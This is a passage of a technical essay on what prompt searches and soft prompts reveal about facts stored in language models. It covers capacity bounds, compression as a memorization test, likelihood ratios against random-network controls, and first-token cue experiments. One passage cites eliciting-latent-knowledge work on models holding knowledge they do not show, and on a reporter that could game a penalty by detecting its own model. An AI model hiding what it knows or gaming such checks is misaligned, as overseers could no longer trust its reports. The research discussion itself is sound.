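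The books may well have been in the training data, but the model reproduced just as much of the fan fiction, which was too recent to have been. English texts can be about twice as long as random ones because the model can predict much of the English by itself. The vector has to supply nearly the same number of bits in all three cases, roughly 4,500 to 4,900, or about 7% of its storage. Chen and colleagues' 983 bits are well within that capacity.

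The usable share of a vector's capacity depends on the model. Llama-3.2-1B could reconstruct 512 tokens of book text and Pythia-1.4B only 160, although their vectors are the same size. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) likewise finds that the fixed model reconstructing the text limits how much a vector can hold. Part of the storage is redundant, because many different vectors give the same output. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that searches for the same text that start from different points often end at vectors far apart.

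The smallest transformer that Kuratov and colleagues tested, Pythia-160M, has vectors of 768 numbers, like BERT-base. With random words, one vector carried about 500 bits, and capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. If BERT-base is similar, OptiPrompt's five vectors could carry around 2,500 bits, over thirty times as much as AutoPrompt's five tokens. The comparison is loose because BERT isn't a next-word model, but it fits the earlier finding that OptiPrompt learned more from the tuning facts than AutoPrompt did.

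### Why most strings need a long text prompt

With ordinary tokens, there are only so many short prompts. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and always outputs the most probable next one, so that a given prompt always leads to the same output. There are $V^m$ prompts of $m$ tokens, and they can produce at most $V^m$ different outputs. But there are $V^n$ strings of $n$ tokens, so the share of them that an $m$-token prompt can produce is at most

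$$\frac{V^m}{V^n} = V^{-(n-m)}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, prompts at least two tokens shorter than the target can produce at most about one in 2.5 billion strings of the target's length. Most random strings therefore need a prompt about as long as themselves, however good the search is.

If the model picks its words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, a prompt can give a probability of 10% or more to at most ten outputs, so the limit rises only tenfold. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if prompts must be shorter than the output by a fixed proportion, then at every sufficiently large length there is some output that none of them makes likely.

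The same count does not rule out any 150-character output for soft prompts of the size that Chen and colleagues used. A single Llama-2 vector has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible settings, far more than the roughly $2^{983}$ strings of that length.

### Compression as a test of memorization

If a short text prompt does produce a long text, most of the text must have come from somewhere other than the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues turn this into a definition of memorization. For a model $M$ and a text $y$, let $x^*$ be the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly $y$. Their compression ratio is

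$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where the bars count tokens. They count a training text as memorized if the ratio is above 1.

They tested the definition on Pythia models, whose training data is public. The ratio never exceeded 1 for any of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, or for any sentence from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. But Pythia-1.4B could compress almost half of a set of famous quotations. It could also compress some Wikipedia sentences from its training data, mostly formulaic ones that appear many times online.

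The news articles are an important control because the counting argument covers only random strings. English is predictable, so a prompt might make a model produce a longer sentence that wasn't in its training data, but this never happened in these tests. A famous quotation is different because the prompt only has to get it started, and the model can then continue from memory.

Compression does not always come from memorization. The prompt "Count from 1 to 1000" is short and its output is very long, but a model can produce that output by counting. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because their main concern is creative works.

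A failure to compress is weaker evidence than a success, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable text prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known efficient method therefore works in every case, though typical cases may be much easier. Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced their gradient search with random search and found slightly worse prompts but the same pattern across the four kinds of text.

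The test also depends on using ordinary tokens. If a soft vector counted as one token, one that produced 150 random characters would have a very high compression ratio, and every random string would look memorized.

The test is useless for LAMA's answers, at least one fact at a time, because each answer is a single token and a prompt has at least one token, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Choosing one token from BERT's vocabulary conveys up to 14.9 bits, and naming an answer from LAMA's list takes only 14.4, so even a one-token prompt can hold enough information to specify the answer, and none of it has to come from the model.

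A shared prompt is different because it has to serve hundreds of facts. AutoPrompt's five-token prompts got 58% of the answers right on the two relations about capitals, where hardly any answer occurs more than once or twice. Five tokens can spell out only about five answers, so nearly all the other correct answers must have come from BERT or from clues in the subjects' names, as with Sarajevo Canton. The argument is much weaker for genre, where one answer accounts for most of the score and five tokens could easily convey it.

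### Forcing a single word

A short text prompt can carry enough information to specify one word, but that doesn't guarantee that a model can be made to produce any word the searcher chooses. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested how often it can in *What's the Magic Word?*. For passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, they searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what followed the passage.

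The search succeeded at least 97% of the time on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B when the target was the word that actually followed in Wikipedia. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the model's 75 most probable next words. This second result is more interesting for factual probing, because the 75 most probable words after "Dante was born in" presumably include dozens of wrong cities.

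When the researchers picked target tokens evenly across the range from most to least likely, the search on Falcon-7B succeeded only 46% of the time. Yet some of the least likely tokens became the top prediction with four or fewer added tokens. Among the targets the search could reach, unlikely ones didn't seem to need longer prompts than likely ones. A token's low probability under a plain prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether another prompt can produce it.

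The 46% is a lower bound, since the search may have missed prompts that work. Ten Falcon tokens can carry 160 bits and the target needs only 16, so limited capacity can't explain the failures. Either the search was too weak or the model doesn't respond to text prompts in enough different ways.

### When "almost anything" holds

Chen and colleagues write that their method can elicit any text from a model. The experiments support something close to this, under four conditions:

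- The searcher already has the target text and can use the model's weights.
- The searcher tunes a separate prompt for that text.
- The prompt consists of vectors that can take any values.
- The text requires fewer bits than the model can extract from those vectors, which is about 4,500 per vector on Llama-3.1-8B and about 500 on Pythia-160M.

Even then, it is an experimental finding about trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a particular search may fail. It can't be true of every possible network. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025), which studies when a network can produce every possible output given the right input, gives a simple counterexample. If one set of weights in an attention layer is all zeros, the layer outputs zero for any input.

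Prompts made of ordinary tokens are much more limited. They can usually force a likely word and sometimes an unlikely one, but they can force a long text only if the prompt is about as long or the model can supply the rest.

### One prompt for many answers

A shared prompt must also lead to different answers for different subjects, and here theory gives stronger limits. They come from attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ computed from the tokens, with weights $a_j$ that sum to 1. Adding one prompt vector gives that vector some share $\lambda$ of the total weight, and the output becomes

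$$(1 - \lambda) \sum_j a_j v_j + \lambda v_p$$

where $v_p$ is the prompt's contribution. Suppose that, without the prompt, a head gives "Dante" a weight of 0.6 and "born" a weight of 0.2. If the prompt takes half the total, these become 0.3 and 0.1. "Dante" still has three times the weight of "born", and no prompt vector can alter that ratio within the layer.

A prompt can easily push the output in one direction. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the subject hardly matters and every subject gets the same answer. It is harder for a prompt to change how the network distinguishes between subjects. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* uses this limit to prove that soft prompts are strictly less powerful than retraining all of a model's weights. The limit is looser in a deep network, because the push from one layer changes the next layer's input and so can change its attention.

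Bhargava and colleagues derive a related limit on how much a prompt can change a layer's output. If the output without the prompt deviates too far from the desired output, no prompt of $k$ vectors can correct it. The threshold grows in proportion to $k$ and rises steeply with the permitted size of the vectors. Ordinary tokens have embeddings of fixed size, while a soft prompt's vectors can grow unless the searcher restricts them. This may be one reason soft prompts are so much more powerful.

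Other proofs concern how many separate answers one prompt can store. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a set of examples that no soft prompt of any length can make a single-layer transformer fit. The examples share a token, and the outputs for that token are related in a way the prompt can't change. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) shows that the number of input–output pairs a transformer can memorize from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

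Yu and colleagues find that when a text prompt is far longer than the question and the answer, the network gives practically the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. This is a result about long answers, so it doesn't explain why AutoPrompt's short prompts produce "jazz" every time. They also show that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing only the text prompt, if the prompt's length can grow only as a fixed power of the answers' length.

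Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive limits on prompting differently, by treating a prompt as evidence that updates the model's predictions. For example, a model trained on flips of coins with every possible bias will give heads a higher probability after a prompt of mostly heads. But no sequence of flips will make it predict as if the coin were either strongly biased towards heads or strongly biased towards tails, with nothing in between, because more flips only narrow its estimate to a single bias. Getting those predictions would require changing the weights.

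Other proofs show that prompts can make a transformer compute practically any function, but most let the prover design the network, whereas a trained model's weights are already set by its training. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes one such proof, in which the network must get deeper as the input gets longer.

Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer, with random rather than designed weights, approximate any function from a broad class of continuous ones. The same prompt serves every input, as in factual probing. It makes the layer imitate a classical statistical method that stores known examples and answers a new question by averaging their answers, giving more weight to the examples closest to the question.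 The weights hold no information about the function, so every correct answer comes from the prompt. Better approximations require more vectors, larger vectors or a wider network, so the proof doesn't imply that five vectors could do this on BERT.

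## What a successful search is evidence of

A search that gets "Ottawa" out of BERT may have drawn on something BERT learned about Mackenzie King, or it may have succeeded without it. Success is good evidence that BERT holds the fact only if success would have been much less likely otherwise. Let $H$ mean that the model holds the fact, in the strict sense that training taught it something about this subject, and let $S$ mean that the search succeeds. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $H$ after a success:

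$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A success multiplies the odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times higher and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Nobody can measure the two chances directly, because nobody has an independent list of what BERT holds. But the published scores put limits on the ratio. Write $h$ for the chance of success on a fact the model holds, $g$ for the chance on a fact it doesn't hold, and $k$ for the share of facts it holds. The score is then

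$$a = k h + (1 - k) g$$

This is an average of $h$ and $g$, so it lies between them. As long as holding a fact doesn't make a right answer less likely, $h$ lies between $a$ and 1, so the ratio $h/g$ lies between $a/g$ and $1/g$. We can use the score of the same search on a randomized BERT as a rough estimate of $g$.

### Continents and capitals

The table applies this to the OptiPrompt scores that Zhong and colleagues published.

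| Relation | Score on trained BERT ($a$) | Control | Control score ($g$) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.3% | All weights random | 72.3% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Capital | 61.3% | Only embeddings random | 11.8% | 5.2 to 8.5 |
| Capital | 61.3% | All weights random | 0.0% | over 140 |

The last ratio isn't infinite, because a true success rate of 0.4% would still produce no hits in 702 tries about one time in twenty.

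If you thought beforehand that BERT had a 50% chance of holding a given fact, a correct continent should raise your estimate to between 54% and 58%. A correct capital should raise it to between 84% and 89%, even with the less favourable control. A miss on continent should change your estimate more than a hit, lowering it to 33% or less, though it doesn't prove that the fact is absent.

These ratios average over answers that differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence. The random network got all 705 Antarctic facts right and none of the other 270, so a correct "Antarctica" is almost no evidence, and a correct "Europe" is stronger evidence than the table suggests. On trained BERT, OptiPrompt got 50.7% of the 270 non-Antarctic facts right. If a BERT that knew nothing about the subject picked evenly among the other six continents, the ratio for "Europe" would be between 3 and 6.

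The random-model scores may also understate $g$, which would make the ratios too high, because a search can fail on a random network even when the answers can be predicted from the tuning facts. On manufacturers, OptiPrompt scored 87.3% on trained BERT and 8.9% on the fully random network, a ratio of nearly 10 or more. But when Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned that random network on the tuning facts, it scored 70.2%. Using 70.2% as $g$ gives a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.4.

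Trained BERT can also guess answers from names, which a random network can do only with help from the tuning facts. If names let BERT guess 30% of capitals correctly (an invented figure), the ratio for capitals would fall to between 2.0 and 3.3.

### When every search succeeds

With unrestricted per-fact soft prompts, the ratio is close to 1. Given enough optimization steps, Chen and colleagues could get the Llama model to produce every TOFU answer with one or two vectors, whether or not it had been trained on TOFU. Both $h$ and $g$ are therefore practically 1, and a successful search barely changes the odds.

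As a search gets stronger, its success can become weaker evidence that the model holds a fact. In an invented example, a short search succeeds on 20% of the facts a model holds and 1% of those it doesn't. A longer search succeeds on 70% and 20%, and an unlimited search succeeds on all of them. The ratio between the two success rates falls from 20 to 3.5 to 1. The unlimited search therefore finds the most "facts", but its success gives no reason to believe that the model holds any of them.

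All this assumes a strict meaning of "holds the fact". Researchers have used looser meanings, often without stating them, which explains some of the disagreement about prompt search.

### "Some prompt produces the answer"

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares research on language models with five philosophical accounts of knowledge. It points out that under LAMA's rules, a model counts as knowing a fact if just one wording of the prompt gets the correct answer.

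The invented author Hina Ameen is a false positive for this standard, because a few vectors made Llama-2 state her parents' jobs even though it had never read about her. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a similar case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report on getting AI models to reveal what they have worked out but don't show in their usual output. Someone asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but a tiny machine replacing a missing part of his brain computed the answer and made his neurons produce it. The report says it would be plainly wrong to explain his answer by saying he learned it in school. A per-fact soft prompt is a bit like that machine, except that it works from outside the model.

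If a model counts as knowing a fact whenever some prompt makes it give the true answer, a strong enough search makes this standard trivial. Suppose some prompt vectors make a model complete "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence", others with "Paris" and others with "Tokyo". Only Florence is true, so only Florence can count as knowledge. If the same holds for every other question, the model counts as knowing every true fact, and so does any other model that a search can steer this well.

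Requiring consistency doesn't help. Under one definition from Fierro and colleagues, a model knows something only if it believes nothing that contradicts it. If one successful prompt is enough for belief, the model also believes that Dante was born in Paris, so it doesn't know that he was born in Florence, and by the same reasoning it knows hardly anything.

Even plain English prompts can cause trouble when there are enough of them. If each of 40 prompts had an independent 2% chance of hitting the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed 55% of the time. (Real prompts overlap a lot, so the true figure would be lower.)

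A search can also produce a false negative, because it may miss the one prompt that works. On a smaller LAMA collection, Jiang and colleagues found that only one of their prompts produced any correct birth dates, so without it BERT would have appeared to know none.

The best way to defend the standard is to fix a short list of prompts in advance. If the model doesn't hold the fact and each of $N$ prompts has at most a chance $q$ of producing it anyway, the chance that at least one does is at most $Nq$. With ten prompts and a $q$ of 0.3%, that limit is 3%, so a success is still evidence that the model holds the fact. With the $2^{65{,}536}$ possible settings of a Llama-2 vector and the same $q$, the limit is far above 100% and therefore useless.

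### "An ordinary question gets the answer"

This is probably closest to what people mean when they say that someone knows a fact, but it can still overstate or understate what a model knows. With the hand-written prompt, BERT correctly gives Porsche as the producer of the Porsche Cayenne, but the prompt contains the answer. An ordinary-looking sentence may also suit the model badly. Few people outside a database project say that one thing "is a subclass of" another, and Jiang and colleagues gained 22.7 points on that relation by changing the prompt to "is a type of". Always giving the most common answer would score only about 16% on that relation, well below either prompt, so the higher score didn't come just from repeating one answer.

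The obvious remedy is to ask several ordinary questions, including some about what follows from the fact. Fierro and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. By the consistency standard, it therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. That seems too harsh, since plenty of people who know that a platypus is a mammal would say, if asked quickly, that mammals don't lay eggs. A looser definition in the same paper, which the model meets, requires only that it probably get the relevant consequences right.

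### "A shared prompt gets the answer"

Reading AutoPrompt's scores as a lower bound on what BERT knows depends on this meaning. The search never uses the test fact, so it can't tailor the prompt to that fact's answer. But a prompt that makes BERT predict "Antarctica" will give the right continent for every Antarctic mountain, including those BERT never learned about.

Philosophers have long held that an answer that is right by luck isn't knowledge, though they disagree about why. Some accounts say a lucky guess isn't a real belief, and others say the guesser has no justification for it. Another account requires the believer to have reached the truth by aiming at it. Fierro and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who carefully convicts the wrong man, after which somebody secretly swaps him for the real killer. The killer goes to prison, but not because of the judge's careful work. In their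 survey, 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with this account. It is hard to apply to a network, which may not aim at anything, but answering "Antarctica" for every mountain seems clearly to fail its requirement.

Snowdon is an example of the opposite error. The model answers "Europe" when given LPAQA's readable prompt, but a tester who had only the gradient-searched prompts would have marked the fact as missing.

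A reasonable reply is to count a successful search as evidence of knowledge only if the same search fails on a network that holds no facts. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar test for a "reporter", an add-on that answers questions by reading a model's internal state. They suggest penalising a reporter that gives plausible answers when attached to many different models, because it probably isn't reading the one it was trained on. They note that the penalty could fail if a reporter detected that model and gave nonsense with any other, since it would then seem to depend on the model's knowledge. PromptGen's prompts may have done much the same, since training rewarded them for failing on the word "None".

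A good prompt should work on any model that has learned the fact, so success on several trained models isn't in itself a sign that the prompt supplies the answer. Jiang and colleagues got 40.1% from BERT-base using prompt weights tuned on BERT-large, slightly more than the 39.6% they got with weights tuned on BERT-base. The more useful comparison is with a network that can't have learned the fact.

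### "The answer costs less than its false rivals"

Even if a strong search can produce any answer, some answers may take more effort than others, measured perhaps in search steps, prompt vectors or bits. One could therefore say that a model holds a fact if the true answer takes less effort to produce than false answers of the same kind.

Several researchers come close to this idea, but they don't define knowledge by it. Fierro and colleagues define belief as high confidence relative to other possible answers, not by search effort. Schwarzschild and colleagues define memorization by the length of the shortest prompt, but don't compare true answers with false ones. Chen and colleagues compare how hard it is to get the same answer from different models.

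Christiano and colleagues write, "We don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge, but they offer some informal signs. One is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and this tracking helps the model perform well. They consider penalising complexity or computing time only as a way to train honest reporters, in the hope that honest answers would be simpler or faster to compute. But if a model represents the world as atoms, for example, translating that into an answer about people in a room could take more work than imitating what a human would say, so the penalty might not favour honest answers.

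### Florence against Paris

To try the rival-answer test on Dante, start from "Dante was born in ___" and search for added vectors that make BERT answer "Florence". Then search for vectors that make it answer "Paris", with the same number of vectors, starting points and step size, and compare the average number of steps. "Paris" may be cheap for anybody because it is such a common answer. To correct for this, run both searches again with the subject blanked out, as Cao and colleagues did to measure what a prompt favours by itself. Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

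| Average steps needed | Florence | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Dante as subject | 60 | 50 |
| No subject | 90 | 45 |

Without a subject, Paris takes 45 fewer search steps than Florence. With Dante as the subject, it takes only 10 fewer. Adding his name therefore narrows the gap by 35 steps, which is some evidence that BERT connects him with Florence. Comparing the two cities only with Dante as the subject would miss this change and suggest that BERT doesn't hold the fact.

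BERT might prefer Florence to Paris only because "Dante" is an Italian name, which would make the result a false positive. One could check this by repeating the test with Italians born elsewhere and with more plausible alternatives than Paris. Ravenna would be a hard one, because Dante died there and texts about him often mention it. If BERT also ranks Florence above Ravenna, it has probably learned more than which cities appear near Dante's name.

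How much optimization an answer needs also depends on the starting prompt. The simplest measure is the number of bits it would take to make the answer certain, $-\log_2 P(o \mid t(s))$, which can be calculated without a search. In the DirectX example of Jiang and colleagues, "DirectX is developed by ___" leaves Intel needing 1.5 bits and Microsoft 3.2, so the false answer needs fewer. With "___ released the DirectX", Microsoft needs 2.6 bits and Intel at least 4.6. A fair test should therefore start from several ordinary prompts. If it measures bits, it amounts to comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers, much as BEAR does.

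### What a tie would mean

Suppose it took as much searching to find a prompt that makes BERT answer Florence as one that makes it answer Paris, and that this was also true with no subject in the prompt. Finding a prompt for Florence would then be no evidence that BERT holds the fact, because the search could have produced a false answer just as easily.

A tie wouldn't show that BERT lacks the fact. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the copy of Llama-2 that had certainly been trained on the TOFU answers needed about as many vectors as the copy that hadn't. The two copies might well have answered an ordinary question differently.

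Noise can also produce a tie. If repeated searches for one fact varied as much as the vector counts in those tests, it would take around 170 searches per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one vector. (They would probably vary less, since the published figure mixes easy questions with hard ones.)

Some ties between answers would be informative. If Florence and Ravenna each took the same amount of searching to find a prompt that makes BERT name them as Dante's birthplace, and other Italian cities took much more, BERT would seem to associate Dante with both cities without having learned which one he was born in.

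### People need cues too

Someone who can't remember where Dante was born may recall it after a hint, and we would still say they knew it. By the same reasoning, a language model that gives the right answer only with a prompt found by search may have known it too.

A hint can help someone recall a fact without giving it away, but some hints would also help people who never learned it. If the question is where Dante was born, "It's on the plaque we saw outside his house" is useless to anyone who wasn't there, but "It's the big city on the Arno" gives the answer to anyone who knows some Italian geography. We can tell the two kinds of hint apart by trying them on people who never learned where Dante was born. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to people instead of networks.

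Changing "is ___ citizen" to "is a citizen of ___" gives the model no information about where Jens Evensen came from. Tuning a vector until the model outputs "Norway" is closer to supplying the answer. A prompt shared across subjects is somewhere in between, and where it falls depends on the relation.

A prompt can also give away part of the answer while a correct response remains some evidence of what the model knows. Picking one word from LAMA's list of 21,000 takes 14.4 bits of information. If the prompt rules out seven-eighths of the list, it supplies 3 bits, and the other 11.4 have to come from the model's memory or from chance.

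### The dispute over the lower bound

The main positions differ over how large $g$ is. Jiang and colleagues and Shin and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on the factual knowledge stored in the model, which is justified only if $g$ is close to zero. Their position is strongest when the new prompt simply fixes the wording and so reveals little about the answers.

Cao and colleagues think that a better prompt mainly fits the benchmark's answers more closely, which implies that $g$ is not far below $h$. One of their reasons is that BERT-large's answers were distributed similarly on LAMA and WIKI-UNI, with a correlation above 0.8 on more than half of the relations, even though the correct answers were distributed very differently. Their explanation fits continents and genres well but capitals badly.

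Zhong and colleagues conclude that searched prompts both learn from the tuning facts and draw on what BERT already holds. They add that their analysis can't say which of these produced a particular answer. This seems the best-supported position, but it doesn't rule out a lower bound altogether. Since $h$ can't exceed 1, the equation for the score gives

$$k \geq \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

For capitals, BERT must hold at least 56% of the facts if $g$ is 11.8%, and at least 45% if $g$ is 30%. For continents, the minimum is 51% if $g$ is the random network's 72.3%, but it drops to 32% if $g$ is 80% and to zero if $g$ is 86.3%. The bound for capitals can therefore stay well above zero despite a fairly large error in $g$, while a moderate error reduces the bound for continents to zero.

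But on capitals the search added nothing, since the hand-written prompt had already scored 62.1%. The relation "country" supports Jiang and Shin better. OptiPrompt raised its score from 31.3% to 57.8%, and models trained only on the tuning facts could predict 131 of the 930 answers, or 14%. With $g$ at 14%, BERT must hold at least 51% of the facts, well above the hand-written prompt's score. So the search raised the lower bound, unless BERT can guess far more countries from names than those models could.

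## Testing recall without supplying the answer

A prompt search ranks its candidates by how often they produce known answers, so the answers can get into the prompt. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for stored facts while using the answer much less, or not at all. They use next-word models, most of them with billions of parameters, so their results are more relevant to current systems than BERT's scores.

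Somebody still has to know the right answer to mark the model's reply. Tests differ in how much of that answer reaches the model or the scoring method beforehand.

### Giving only the first token

A language model that predicts one token at a time usually gives a wrong answer if its first token is wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with the correct first token and let the model finish.

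The researchers tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude questions with single-token answers (about a tenth of the total), because the cue would then be the whole answer. Another language model graded the replies.

The cue corrected 22% of the smallest model's errors and between 40% and 50% of the errors of 13 other models, including the largest. It corrected 46% of Llama-3.1 8B's 4,628 errors but turned 5.5% of its correct answers into wrong ones. A random token in the same place lowered every model's accuracy, by 23 percentage points on average, so the gain doesn't come just from starting the reply for the model.

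### How much one token gives away

The probability of an answer $a$ with tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_L$ is a product, so its cost in bits is a sum:

$$-\log_2 P(a \mid q) = -\log_2 P(t_1 \mid q) \; - \; \log_2 P(t_2, \ldots, t_L \mid q, t_1)$$

The cue supplies the first term in full, so the model has to supply only the second. If the model gave the correct first token a probability of one in a thousand, the cue provides about 10 bits. That is a large hint, since 14.4 bits are enough to identify any answer on LAMA's list.

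The next table groups the errors by where the correct first token stood in the model's own ranking, averaged over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Corrected by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2–5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6–50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

The most convincing cases of recall are those where the right token ranked second to fifth without the cue, because the cue then added little information. Successes beyond rank 1,000 are harder to interpret, because the cue may have given the answer away. Someone asked for an Elizabethan playwright whose name starts with "Mar" may well say Marlowe without knowing anything about the play in question.

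The gain also grew with the number of characters in the token, which suggests that some of it comes from the hint. But even with one-character cues, Llama-3.1 8B gained 12 points on a strict string match.

As a further control, Sok and colleagues gave two Llama models the most likely wrong token from their own shortlists. On the TriviaQA questions where the 8B model had such a token, its accuracy was 66.3% without a cue, 86.1% with the right token and 51.7% with the wrong one. They infer that narrowing the range of answers doesn't help unless the cue is right. But a model that was only guessing would show the same pattern, because it would also be helped by true hints and misled by false ones. Separating recall from guessing requires a comparison that doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right.

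### One question, two starts

The crossed-cue control makes that comparison. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and the model's software splits "Paris" into "P" and "aris". (Paris and London are the researchers' own illustration. The partner question and the numbers in the next table are invented.) The test goes as follows:

1. Check that the model didn't already have the right start in mind. The tokens that make up 95% of its probability for the first position must not include "P".
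2. Find a partner question from the same dataset with the same type of answer, such as the host of the 1908 Olympics, which was London. Choose it so that the model gives "P" and "L" similar probabilities as first tokens.
3. Start the reply to the 1900 question with "P" and let the model finish, then do the same with "L".
4. Do both again for the 1908 question, where "L" is the correct start.
5. For each continuation, measure the model's average uncertainty (entropy) about the next token. Lower uncertainty means more confidence.

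| Average uncertainty | 1900, "P" | 1900, "L" | 1908, "P" | 1908, "L" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses a famous city | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model that knows both hosts | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The guessing model continues "P" more easily whatever the year, so it favors the correct start for 1900 and the wrong one for 1908, and scores 50%. The model that has learned both hosts favors the correct start for both years.

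Sok and colleagues tested four models and reported results for the questions on which the two starts' probabilities differed by a factor of at most 2.7. The last column converts each result into $r$, the share of answers recognized. This conversion assumes that a model always favors the correct start when it recognizes the answer and otherwise favors either start with equal probability, so the preference equals $r + (1 - r)/2$.

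| Model | Questions | Correct start favored | Implied share recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 28% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 20% |

All four are far above chance, but on this reading the models recognized the answer to at most a third of the questions. The questions were hard, though, because step 1 keeps only those where the correct start was missing from the model's shortlist.

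Confidence also helped in choosing an answer. When the researchers kept whichever of the two continuations Llama-3.1 8B was more confident about, it got 25.3% of the questions exactly right, compared with 15.3% without cues. Choosing between the two at random would have given about 15%, because the model got 30.1% right with the correct cue alone, and a wrong cue almost never leads to a right answer.

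The control rules out several explanations. Each token is the correct cue for one question and the wrong cue for another, so the effect can't come from some tokens being easier to continue. To the extent that the matching is good, the type of answer and the first token's initial probability can't explain the effect either.

This test doesn't rule out guessing from names. If the question is where a Norwegian politician was born, "O" may continue to "Oslo" more confidently than "L" continues to "Lima", even if the model has never read about this politician. Both answers are cities, and both starts could have had the same probability. For Llama-3.1 8B, matching on finer types, such as city or country, only lowered the share of question pairs that favored the correct cues from 72.2% to 68.8%. But these types don't control for nationality. To do that, the partner question would have to be about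 another Norwegian politician, born in a different Norwegian town, much as Ravenna was the hard rival for Florence.

### Finding the start without the answer

Someone who doesn't know the answer can't supply its first token, so Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try each of the 36 letters and digits as the first character and kept the answer to which the model gave the highest total probability. This raised accuracy on a strict string match from 50.0% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.0% from ordinary beam search, which extends several partial answers at once. But for 64.2% of the questions, at least one of the 36 attempts was right.

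The model's own mistake was the main obstacle to identifying the correct first character by confidence. On questions where its first character had been wrong, the model continued the correct character more confidently than the median alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong character only 40% of the time.

Sampled reasoning also keeps the answer out of the prompt. The researchers had the models reason step by step 16 times per question and counted an error as solved if any attempt was right. For Llama-3.1 8B, this solved 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The researchers treat this overlap as evidence that the cue mostly reaches facts the models had stored. The evidence is fairly modest, because 16 attempts also give a model 16 chances to guess correctly, and an answer that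 is easy to guess is probably easier to reach by either method.

### Ranking answers instead of producing them

A multiple-choice exam shows the student the right answer without saying which one it is. *Inside-Out* uses a similar idea to define knowledge. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ from a list of candidates, and let $S$ be some method of scoring answers with the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

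$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with a score from a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranked answers better than every output score, they counted the difference as hidden knowledge.

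They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidate answers to each question were the distinct answers among 1,000 samples from the model. For the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced the correct answer, they added it from the dataset.

One question asked Gemma who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code.

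| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

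Gemma would nearly always answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones. The probe beat every output score for all three models on all four relations, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In roughly 7% to 9% of the questions, depending on how they are counted, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

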